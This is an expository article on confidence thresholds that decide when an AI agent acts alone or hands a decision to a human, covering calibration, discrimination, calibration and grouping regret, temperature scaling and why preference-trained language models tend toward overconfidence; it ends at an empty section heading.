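# How AI handoff rules fail when the model's confidence is wrong

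## How a handoff rule based on confidence works

A handoff rule decides whether an AI system acts on its own or passes the decision to a human. Engineers needed such rules in the 1950s, when they built machines to read printed characters and had to set aside the characters that a machine would probably misread. Researchers have since studied the problem under several names, including the reject option, selective prediction and learning to defer. The same problem now arises for agents, which are systems in which a language model plans a task, calls software tools and changes files or records over many steps.

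Many handoff rules depend on a single number, called confidence, which is the estimated probability that each action the system proposes is correct. If the confidence is below a threshold, a human takes over; otherwise the system acts. The weakness is that this estimate usually comes from the same system whose mistakes the human is there to catch.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug. It reads the bug report, searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests and produces a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. A person or an automated system must then decide whether to merge the patch. If the system gives the patch a confidence of 0.8, it merges the patch when the threshold is 0.75 but sends it to a developer when the threshold is 0.9.

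A confidence score such as 0.8 can be produced in several ways. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. Another is to read the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next word. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that uses word probabilities twice. Before any repair begins, a language model reads the bug report and must answer "success" or "failure", and the probability of "success" is the score. After the repair, another model call judges the finished patch and produces a second score. The system compares scores with thresholds in the same way as other handoff rules, but a developer still reviews every patch that passes, so the threshold controls what reaches a human rather than what goes ahead without one.

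Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the announcement of a new version of the coding agent Devin, described something closer to a handoff. Devin rated its confidence green, yellow or red, waited for the user's approval when it was unsure of its plan, and otherwise proceeded. Cognition's current documentation, *Interactive Planning*, describes a simpler default in which Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds.

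*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes in detail a system outside programming that uses numerical confidence to decide when to act alone. The system is a sales assistant that handles price quotes for business customers. After each customer message or change in costs, it must choose whether to commit to the quote, commit with conditions or hold, and whether a manager should review it. A language model answers both as multiple-choice questions, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the most likely option. The threshold is 0.739 for the commitment question and 0.619 for the manager question. If either confidence falls short, a slower model reviews the decision, and if that model's confidence is below 0.997, the salesperson decides. Of 1,512 simulated decisions, the assistant made 38.0 percent alone and left 19.5 percent to the salesperson. Fixed pricing rules in ordinary code sent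 the other 42.5 percent to a manager regardless of confidence, so in this system they caused more handoffs than the confidence rule did.

### Deriving the threshold

Let c_h be the cost of handing the patch over, which is mostly the developer's time, and c_w the cost of merging a wrong patch. Merging a correct patch costs nothing. Assume also that the developer always decides correctly. If p really is the probability that the patch is correct, merging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, while handing it over costs c_h for certain. Merging is therefore cheaper when

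(1 − p) × c_w < c_h, or equivalently p > 1 − c_h/c_w.

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a wrong patch takes an hour to find and undo. The threshold is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. At a confidence of 0.8, merging leads to 12 minutes of repair work on average, less than the 15 minutes for a review, so the system merges the patch. At 0.7 the average is 18 minutes, so the developer should review it. If the bug is in payment software, where a wrong patch creates 25 hours of work, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the patch with confidence 0.8 goes to the developer, even though the agent hasn't changed. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected loss when the confidence is accurate, and that a constant bias in either direction increases the loss.

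The rule comes from work on character-reading machines. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or noisy print as a statistical decision problem. The designer assigns a weight to each kind of outcome, including rejection, and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and set out the cost structure used above, with one cost for any error, a smaller one for any rejection and none for a correct reading. In the notation of *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026), Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label is below 1 − λ, where λ is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, or c_h/c_w. Chow (1970) later analyzed how the error rate trades off against the rejection rate.

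Developers make mistakes too. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces Chow's fixed penalty for rejection with an expert who can be wrong. If only errors count, the best policy hands a case over when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. If asking also carries a penalty c_h, and the developer decides correctly with probability q, the expected loss from handing over is c_h + (1 − q) × c_w. Acting then has the lower expected loss when p > q − c_h/c_w. With q = 0.9, the threshold in the 15-minute example drops from 0.75 to 0.65, so assuming the developer is always right sets it somewhat too high.

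In Liu and Du's assistant, code applies the threshold. A designer can instead let the model choose between acting and escalating, in which case the effective threshold depends on the model's behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this by telling eight models how accurate a simple predictor had been on similar cases, then asking whether to implement the answer or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100 percent, meaning that on the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even if the predictor had always been right. The prompts didn't say how bad an error would be compared with an unnecessary escalation, so none of these values is wrong in itself. But a company that switched between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano would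 see a very different share of cases escalated without having changed its policy.

### Calibration and discrimination

The derivation assumed that p is the true probability of success. This holds on average if the agent is calibrated, meaning that a share p of the cases given confidence p turn out correct. For example, 80 of every 100 patches to which a calibrated agent gives confidence 0.8 are good. An overconfident system's stated confidence is higher than its observed success rate, and an underconfident system's is lower. The calibration curve plots the observed success rate against the stated confidence, and for a calibrated system it is the diagonal.

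A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding which outputs to hand off. Lin and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which outputs are more likely to be correct. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 60 of them correct, and gives every patch a confidence of 0.6. If it hands off patches that score below 0.75, the developer gets all 100, and if the threshold is 0.5, the developer gets none. No threshold can separate the 40 incorrect patches from the others, because all 100 have the same score.

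The constant score lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence ranks successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

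The common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed success rate. To compute it, an analyst sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Three invented scores for the same 100 patches show how far ECE and AUROC can diverge.

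| Confidence given to the patches | ECE | AUROC | Outcome at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every patch | 0 | 0.5 | Developer gets all 100 |
| 0.9 for 50 patches (45 correct), 0.3 for the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.81 | System merges 50, of which 5 are wrong |
| 0.95 for all 60 correct patches, 0.85 for all 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 | System merges all 100, of which 40 are wrong |

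The score in the bottom row ranks the patches perfectly, and a threshold of 0.9 would sort them without a mistake. But the costs set the threshold at 0.75, where the perfect ranking doesn't help.

Real systems show the same separation. Liu and Du compared their assistant with a baseline that followed the pricing rules and sent a manager only what those rules required. The rules did not cover 49 risky cases. The baseline missed all of them, with an AUROC of 0.500, but still had the higher accuracy on the manager question because such cases were rare and it raised no false alarms. The assistant reached an AUROC of 0.742. It sent 11 of the 49 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. Cognition's evidence for Devin's ratings also concerns only discrimination. Users were twice as likely to merge the code from a green session as from a red one. Merge rates of 80 and 40 percent would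 fit that statement, and so would 20 and 10 percent, but the difference matters greatly when a threshold is derived from costs.

Lin and colleagues note that ECE depends on the number of bins and how the analyst draws them, and that these choices can reverse the ranking of two methods. Large differences are more trustworthy. For example, on the commitment question, Liu and Du found an ECE of 0.016 for confidence read from the option probabilities and 0.125 for confidence that the same model stated in words.

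### The share of cases handled and the errors among them

Raising the threshold makes the system handle fewer cases and, if the ranking is any good, get a smaller share of them wrong. With the score in the middle row of the table, the system can hand over every patch, merge half of them with 10 percent of those wrong, or merge all of them with 40 percent wrong. Real scores take many values, so they give many such options, which form the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles, and risk is the error rate among them.

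A designer can also pick a point on this curve without using costs. Chow's 1957 paper offered this alternative, which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. Liu and Du chose their thresholds so that at most 10 percent of the accepted decisions on a validation set were wrong. In the later test, 10.6 percent of the commitment decisions that the assistant settled alone were wrong, close to the target.

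Cambronero and colleagues tested an agent on 174 bugs reported by people, and its patches passed a held-out test 11 percent of the time. Filtering both bugs and patches with moderate settings raised the success rate among the remaining patches to 35 percent. Stricter settings raised it to 53 percent but left patches for fewer bugs. They argue that the scores don't need to be strictly calibrated here, provided that the bugs more likely to be fixed get higher scores. This is right for their purpose, because stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. A designer who tunes the threshold on past cases, or who shows developers the ten highest-scoring patches each day, uses only that order. A threshold computed from costs does require calibration, because a score of 0.75 has to mean a 75 percent chance of success.

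### Why confidence may be low, and what the rule requires

Confidence can be low for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. An agent has this kind of uncertainty when a bug is in a company's private code library that its training data did not cover. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for any model given the same inputs. For example, a bug report may fit two different intended behaviours without showing which one its writer meant. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind the training data did not cover, such as a program in a language absent from that data.

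*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) ties ambiguity rejection to regions where the correct label is unclear, and novelty rejection to regions with little or no training data. Chow's rule uses only the probability of the most likely label, so it rejects a novel input only if the model's confidence happens to be low for that input.

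A handoff rule with a cost-based threshold needs confidence scores that are accurate near the threshold, but not everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 then makes no difference to the decision. An error that moves a score from 0.96 to 0.88 is therefore harmless, but one that moves it from 0.76 to 0.84 makes the model keep a case it should have handed off. A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that scores are accurate near the threshold, because ECE averages over the whole range and most cases may lie far from the threshold.

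The system's confidence must also rank cases correctly by how likely it is to get them wrong. Otherwise, it will be no more likely to err on the cases it hands to the human than on the ones it keeps.

Calibration and AUROC both have to hold on the inputs the system receives in use. They describe a model on a particular set of cases, so either can change when the cases change, even if the model stays the same. As a partial precaution, one version of Cambronero and colleagues' filter accepts a fixed top percentage of the current patches, which reduces the risk from scores that drift when the bugs or the model change. This keeps the number of patches shown to developers steady, but it cannot restore a ranking that no longer holds on the new bugs.

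## What a wrong confidence score costs

A wrong confidence score does harm only when it changes a decision, so the harm depends on both the size of the errors and where they fall relative to the threshold. Regret measures this harm as the difference between a rule's expected loss and that of the best available decision.

### A constant bias

The simplest error adds the same amount, m, to every score. A patch whose true probability of being correct is r then has a confidence of r + m, and the rule hands it over when r + m < t, or r < t − m. An accurate score with a threshold of t − m would lead to the same decisions. If the model is overconfident, m is positive, so the effective threshold is lower than the costs justify and the system hands over too few patches. The system hands over too many if the model is underconfident, because m is then negative.

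In the coding agent example, a review takes 15 minutes, a wrong patch takes an hour to repair, and the threshold is 0.75. If every score is 0.1 too high, the effective threshold is 0.65. A patch with a 0.70 probability of being correct then scores 0.80, so the system merges it. The expected repair time is 18 minutes, 3 more than a review would have taken. If every score is 0.1 too low, the effective threshold is 0.85. A patch with a 0.80 probability of being correct then goes to the developer, who spends 15 minutes reviewing it to avoid an expected 12 minutes of repair. In both cases, the error changes the decision only for patches whose true probability lies between 0.75 and the effective threshold.

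The loss grows with the bias, and can quadruple when the bias doubles. Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 patches are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bias of 0.1 puts 100 of them on the wrong side of the threshold, at an average loss of 3 minutes each, or 300 minutes in total. A bias of 0.2 puts 200 on the wrong side, and because some of these are farther from the threshold, the average loss rises to 6 minutes and the total to 1,200.

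When errors do a lot of damage, overconfidence has a much worse worst case than underconfidence. An unnecessary handoff wastes at most the review, c_h, whereas an unwarranted action can lose up to c_w − c_h more than handing over would. In the payment-software example, a wrong patch creates 25 hours of work and the threshold is 0.99. If scores are 0.05 too low, the developer reviews every patch and wastes at most 15 minutes on each. If they are 0.05 too high, the system merges a patch whose true probability of being correct is 0.94, with 90 minutes of expected repair work.

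Overconfidence also seems to be the more common error in language models. To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju repeated their escalation test without stating an accuracy in the prompt, then looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. The inferred estimate was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case. The method assumes that a model treats its own estimate like a number in the prompt, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall tendency toward overconfidence.

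### The loss at each score

A real confidence score is usually wrong by different amounts at different values, so we need the calibration curve c(p), the observed success rate of cases with confidence p. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derived the loss from miscalibration for any choice between two options, such as whether to hand off a case.

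Acting on a case with confidence p costs (1 − c(p)) × c_w on average. Handing it over costs c_h, which equals (1 − t) × c_w by the definition of the threshold. The difference between the two is c_w × |c(p) − t|. The rule pays this difference only if it picks the more expensive option, and it does so when p is on one side of the threshold and c(p) is on the other. The calibration regret for each case is therefore

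c_w × |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) fall on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not include the gap between p and c(p). Four invented cases show the consequence, with the threshold at 0.75 and c_w at 60 minutes.

| Confidence | Observed success rate | System's decision | Cheaper decision | Loss per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.78 | Merge | Merge | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.72 | Merge | Hand over | 1.8 minutes |
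| 0.85 | 0.30 | Merge | Hand over | 27 minutes |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | Hand over | Merge | 3 minutes |

The patches with confidence 0.99 have a calibration error of 21 points, but this adds no loss because their confidence and actual success rate are on the same side of the threshold. The patches with confidence 0.78 have an error of only 6 points, which does add loss because the threshold lies between the two values. If the developer is right only with probability q, the formula still holds with the threshold t adjusted to q − c_h/c_w.

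### Repairing the loss by moving the threshold

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, among all rules that use only the score, the one that acts when c(p) is at least t has the lowest expected loss. A designer can apply this rule by recalibrating, which means replacing each score with the success rate observed at that score, and keeping the threshold at t. The designer can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold to the score where the calibration curve reaches t.

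Moving the threshold works if the curve never falls as the score rises. A single cutoff then gives the right decision at every score, because scores above the crossing point have a success rate of at least t and scores below it have a lower one. If every score is too high by m, the curve is c(p) = p − m and the new threshold is t + m. The coding agent whose scores are all 0.1 too high needs a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.75.

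If accuracy falls as confidence rises over part of the range, a single cutoff may not be enough. Suppose patches with confidence 0.60 are correct 80 percent of the time, those with 0.80 are correct 60 percent of the time and those with 0.95 are correct 97 percent of the time. If merging is worthwhile only when a patch has at least a 75 percent chance of being correct, the system should merge the patches at 0.60 and 0.95 and hand over those at 0.80. No single cutoff on the original scores can do that, but a cutoff of 0.75 works after recalibration, which changes 0.60 to 0.80 and 0.80 to 0.60.

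Moving the threshold and recalibrating the score both require past outcomes to estimate the curve, but a moved threshold is right for only one ratio of costs. When the agent switches from ordinary code to payment software, the designer has to find the score at which patches succeed 99 percent of the time, a search that recalibration makes unnecessary. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that a score avoids calibration regret at every threshold only if it is perfectly calibrated.

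### Cases that share a score but differ in risk

Recalibration can remove all the calibration regret and still leave an expensive rule. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, with c_h = 1 and c_w = 10, so the threshold is 0.9. The system succeeds on 95 percent of the 600 routine tasks and 70 percent of the 400 difficult ones, but assigns every task a confidence of 0.94.

The system acts on all 1,000 tasks. It fails on 30 routine tasks and 120 difficult ones, at a total cost of 1,500. The overall success rate is 85 percent, so recalibration changes every score to 0.85, which is below the threshold. Humans then handle every task, and the cost falls to 1,000. A rule that could distinguish the two groups would reduce the cost further by acting on the routine tasks and handing over the difficult ones.

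| Rule | Cost of errors | Cost of handoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every task (confidence 0.94) | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Hand over every task (recalibrated to 0.85) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Act on routine tasks, hand over difficult ones | 300 | 400 | 700 |

The original rule has a regret of 800. Miscalibration accounts for 500 of it, which matches the formula's 10 × |0.85 − 0.90| = 0.5 per task. The remaining 300 is grouping regret, the loss from giving the same score to cases that call for different decisions. The system wrongly kept 400 difficult tasks before recalibration and wrongly hands over 600 routine ones after it. Each routine task costs 1 for a human to handle but would have cost 0.5 in expected errors.

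No threshold can recover the 300, because the score is constant. Recalibrating again wouldn't help, since 0.85 is already the correct average, though it isn't the chance of success on any individual task. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a similar example from weather forecasting. Two calibrated forecasts can give different chances of rain for the same day, 60 percent and 30 percent, because each number is an average over a different set of days. To separate routine tasks from difficult ones, the designer needs information about the tasks beyond the score.

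Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure the spread of risk at a given score by the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true success probabilities among cases with that score. It is 0.015 in the example. The grouping loss alone does not determine the regret, because differences in risk matter only when they put some cases on the other side of the threshold from the average. If about 904 tasks instead succeeded 89 percent of the time and the other 96 succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, the average and the variance would be almost the same, but every task would be below the threshold and handing them all over would be right.

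The variance does put a ceiling on the regret. If V is the grouping loss and d is the distance between c(p) and t, the grouping regret per case is at most

½ × c_w × (√(V + d²) − d).

For the 1,000 tasks, this gives a maximum loss of about 411, compared with the actual 300. The maximum is largest when d is zero, meaning the average success rate is exactly at the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that some loss is then unavoidable, at least c_w × V per case, or 150 for 1,000 tasks with the same variance. When the average is far from the threshold, differences between cases are less likely to change the best decision, and a score on the wrong side of the threshold is usually the greater problem.

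Grouping regret is harder to measure than calibration regret. Scores and outcomes are enough to estimate a calibration curve, but nobody observes the true success probability of an individual case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping regret by dividing the inputs into regions and comparing success rates between regions at the same score. This misses differences within a region, so the estimate tends to be too low. They tested it with six pretrained hate-speech detectors on 14 datasets, at 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimate explained about half of the variation in the gains from going beyond recalibration, for example by retraining a model's last layer. ECE and AUROC each explained a tenth or less.

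Confidence errors in different groups can cancel out, making the overall average look accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred that GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to its actual 78 percent. But the estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. Raising the threshold for both would reduce the excess automatic decisions on the comments but add unnecessary handoffs on the loans.

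### When the score still separates the groups

Now suppose the 600 routine tasks have a confidence of 0.97 and the 400 difficult ones have 0.92. Both scores are above 0.9, so the system still acts on everything. The cost is still 1,500 and the regret is still 800.

This time all of the regret comes from miscalibration. The difficult tasks succeed 70 percent of the time, so acting on each one adds 10 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 2 to the regret, or 800 in total. The scores for the routine tasks are slightly too high as well, but this does no harm because the scores and the success rate are both above the 0.90 threshold. The calibration curve rises from 0.70 at a score of 0.92 to 0.95 at a score of 0.97, so a higher threshold can separate the two groups. Raising it to 0.95 sends the difficult tasks to a human and leaves the routine ones with the system. This reduces the cost to 700 and the regret to zero,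 even though every score is still wrong.

The designer can make this repair without knowing either success rate precisely, as long as they know that tasks scored 0.97 succeed more than 90 percent of the time and tasks scored 0.92 do not.

### Why ECE is a loose guide to the loss

ECE gets slightly worse with this change, rising from 0.09 when all tasks shared the score of 0.94 to 0.10 with separate scores. This is misleading, because a new threshold can now remove the whole regret, which no threshold could do with the shared score. AUROC does reflect the improvement, rising from 0.5 to about 0.74.

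ECE sets an upper bound on calibration regret. When t lies between p and c(p), |c(p) − t| is at most |c(p) − p|. Averaged over all cases, calibration regret is therefore at most c_w × ECE. For the shared score of 0.94, the bound is 900 and the actual regret is 500.

The limit may be too high to be useful when errors are expensive. If a wrong payment patch costs 25 hours, even an ECE of 0.02 allows a regret of 30 minutes per patch. Regret reaches that level if every patch has a confidence of 0.99 but only 97 percent are correct. The system then merges them all at an average cost of 45 minutes each, three times that of having the developer review every one.

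Conversely, a forecast with a high ECE may cause no loss. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecast that gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half of the days and 60 percent on the rest. It rains on 20 percent of the first group of days and 80 percent of the second. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50 percent would make the same choices after recalibration.

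Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments with hate-speech detectors. ECE and three related measures were very poor predictors of the gain from isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to past outcomes. The researchers' estimate of calibration regret explained 88 percent of the variation in that gain.

### Calibration Decision Loss

Calibration regret depends on the costs. In the original 1,000-task example, where every score is 0.94, the loss from miscalibration is 500 at a threshold of 0.9. If a handoff cost 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.94 and the loss would be 900. At a threshold of 0.8 or 0.95 there would be no loss, because the score and the success rate would be on the same side of the threshold. This is a difficulty for a company that sells a model to many customers, because it doesn't know which of these thresholds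 they will use.

Hu and Wu propose Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) for this situation. For a single decision problem, they measure how much the average payoff of a person who trusts the scores would rise if each score were replaced by its observed success rate. For a handoff rule, this increase is the calibration regret. CDL is the largest such increase over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, including problems with more than two options. A low CDL therefore guarantees that miscalibration lowers the average payoff only slightly in any of these problems, relative to the range of payoffs.

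CDL, the worst-case loss, provably lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. An ECE of 0.1 can therefore mean a worst-case loss anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, depending largely on how the errors are distributed across the scores.

An example in Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, comes very close to the upper limit. A forecast gives a 50.01 percent chance of rain on half the days, and it never rains on them. On the other days it gives 49.99 percent, and it always rains. Someone who takes an umbrella at 50 percent or more is wrong every day, but would be right every day after recalibration. The loss is 1, the whole range of the payoff, and the ECE is about 0.5. Changing each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point, to exactly 50 percent, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so a score can be very close to a calibrated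 one and still lead to the wrong choice every time.

Calibration regret is near its lower limit when small errors are spread over many scores. In an example adapted from Hu and Wu, an agent's scores take 100 evenly spaced values, with equally many tasks at each, and every score is 0.01 too high, so the ECE is 0.01. A threshold can fall between the score and the success rate at only one of the 100 values, so the calibration regret is at most 0.0001 × c_w per task. If all the tasks had the same score and the same error, the regret could reach 0.01 × c_w per task, a hundred times as much.

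CDL is hard to measure when scores can take any value. If almost every task has its own score, there is only one outcome per score and no success rate to compare it with. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample of scores and outcomes is enough to estimate CDL in general. The paper therefore compares the original scores only with corrections of a restricted kind. If a correction may never reverse the order of two scores, the loss can be estimated from a manageable amount of data. Isotonic regression then does about as well as the best such correction for every decision problem at once. This restriction suits a designer who trusts the ranking of the scores but not their values. It would miss the gain from recalibrating scores when the success rate falls as the score rises.

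*Cutoff Calibration Error*, a related measure, avoids estimating a success rate at every score. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) defines it over ranges of scores, such as all scores above a threshold. For each range, an analyst compares the predicted number of successes with the actual number, and the error is the largest gap as a share of all cases. The separate scores of 0.97 and 0.92 predict 950 successes in 1,000 tasks, but 850 occur, so the error is 0.10. The measure is never larger than ECE, because overestimates and underestimates within a range offset each other. Gopalan and colleagues note that no order-preserving correction could gain more than twice this error. Both CDL and Cutoff Calibration Error are zero when all 1,000 tasks have the recalibrated score of 0.85, although using that score still costs 300 more than telling the two groups apart.

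## Why trained models are too confident on familiar tasks

Confidence can be wrong even on inputs that closely resemble the training data. Part of the error comes from training, which can reward a model for raising its confidence after its accuracy has stopped improving.

### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) documented the problem in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen much more than its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for the older network.

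Training a classifier usually means minimising the log loss, which for each picture is −log of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Suppose a network with two possible labels is right on every training picture and on 80 percent of new ones. If its confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.99 everywhere, its average loss falls from 0.22 to 0.01 on the training pictures but rises from 0.50 to 0.93 on the new ones. Its accuracy doesn't change on either set. Training responds only to the loss on the training pictures, so it keeps pushing confidence up.

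Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its loss on test pictures got worse while the share it misclassified fell from 29 to 27 percent. An engineer who keeps the most accurate version of such a network therefore keeps an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks had higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. The researchers did not claim that any of these features causes miscalibration.

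### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple correction removes most of this error. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each label k and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the conversion, so the confidence becomes

max over k of exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The designer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on examples held back from training. The label with the largest logit stays the same, so the correction cannot affect accuracy. The correction reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method, which allowed a separate factor for each label, learned nearly the same factor for all of them. This suggests that the logits were too large by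 about the same proportion for every label.

With two labels, temperature scaling changes the level of confidence but not the ranking of cases. If p is the original confidence and q the new one, then

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/T).

Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces odds of 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. For a rule with a threshold of 0.75, this correction has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.9. Routine and difficult tasks that had the same score before the correction still have the same score after it.

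With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence. Suppose a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.52, 0.479 and 0.001 on one picture, and 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23 on another. The second picture has the higher confidence before scaling. At T = 2, the first has 0.50 and the second 0.43, because flattening lowers the top probability less when only one other label has a substantial probability. A temperature also suits only data like those used to fit it, and it can fail on inputs far from the training data.

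### Why next-token training can produce calibrated probabilities

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Pretraining also minimises log loss, yet base models are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

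Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all these questions would reduce the expected log loss, from 0.696 to 0.673 if there are two possible answers. The correction is simple, so a model trained to reduce log loss should already have learned it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support but no proof, that real training finds every easy correction.

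This argument concerns the loss on new text. The image classifiers had lowered their loss on the pictures they were trained on in a way that raised it on new ones. Pretraining typically uses most passages only once or a few times, which probably reduces that kind of overfitting.

The argument also has a condition that matters for agents. The model can make the correction only if it can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. This is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but much less plausible for a problem that takes a page of reasoning, because the model reaches the answer only by working through the reasoning.

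Nakkiran and colleagues tested both predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They asked each model every question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation of trivia and mathematics, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. The same models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. On easy problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the others was often small. If 30 of 50 attempts agree on an answer, the confidence is 0.6, and a system with a handoff threshold of 0.75 hands over a case it would probably have got right.

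### What preference training changes

A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training maximises a reward instead of minimising log loss, which changes which probabilities are best.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, of which A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose the model earns one point for a correct answer and gives answer A with probability a. Its expected reward is

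0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a,

which is highest at a = 1. The best strategy is always to answer A. Anyone who reads confidence from the model's probabilities then finds a confidence of 1 for an answer that is right 70 percent of the time. Developers usually penalise large departures from the original model, so training tends to stop short of this extreme.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that models trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on several tasks. We would expect this if RLHF had mainly exaggerated existing differences in probability. In the two-answer example, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 changes a probability of 0.7 to 0.89, and a temperature of 2.5 changes it back. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature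 could fix.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. GPT-4 could still be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93 percent of the time when their average probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar probability, so a handoff rule with a threshold of 0.95 would have let through many more of its errors. The paper suggested that calibration may improve with scale. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly.

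Their 2025 measurements also included three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because DPO does not use the log loss that imitation training keeps. Across the larger set of models, those trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated and typically overconfident. The 2026 escalation tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju were consistent with this.

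If preference training has distorted the token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a number may work better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated was better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. The opposite was true of Liu and Du's sales assistant, so a designer has to compare both methods on the task itself.

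Another method, from *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is trained to predict a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF can shift calibration unevenly. On three benchmarks, it improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent or more compared with earlier corrections.

### How grading rewards a guess

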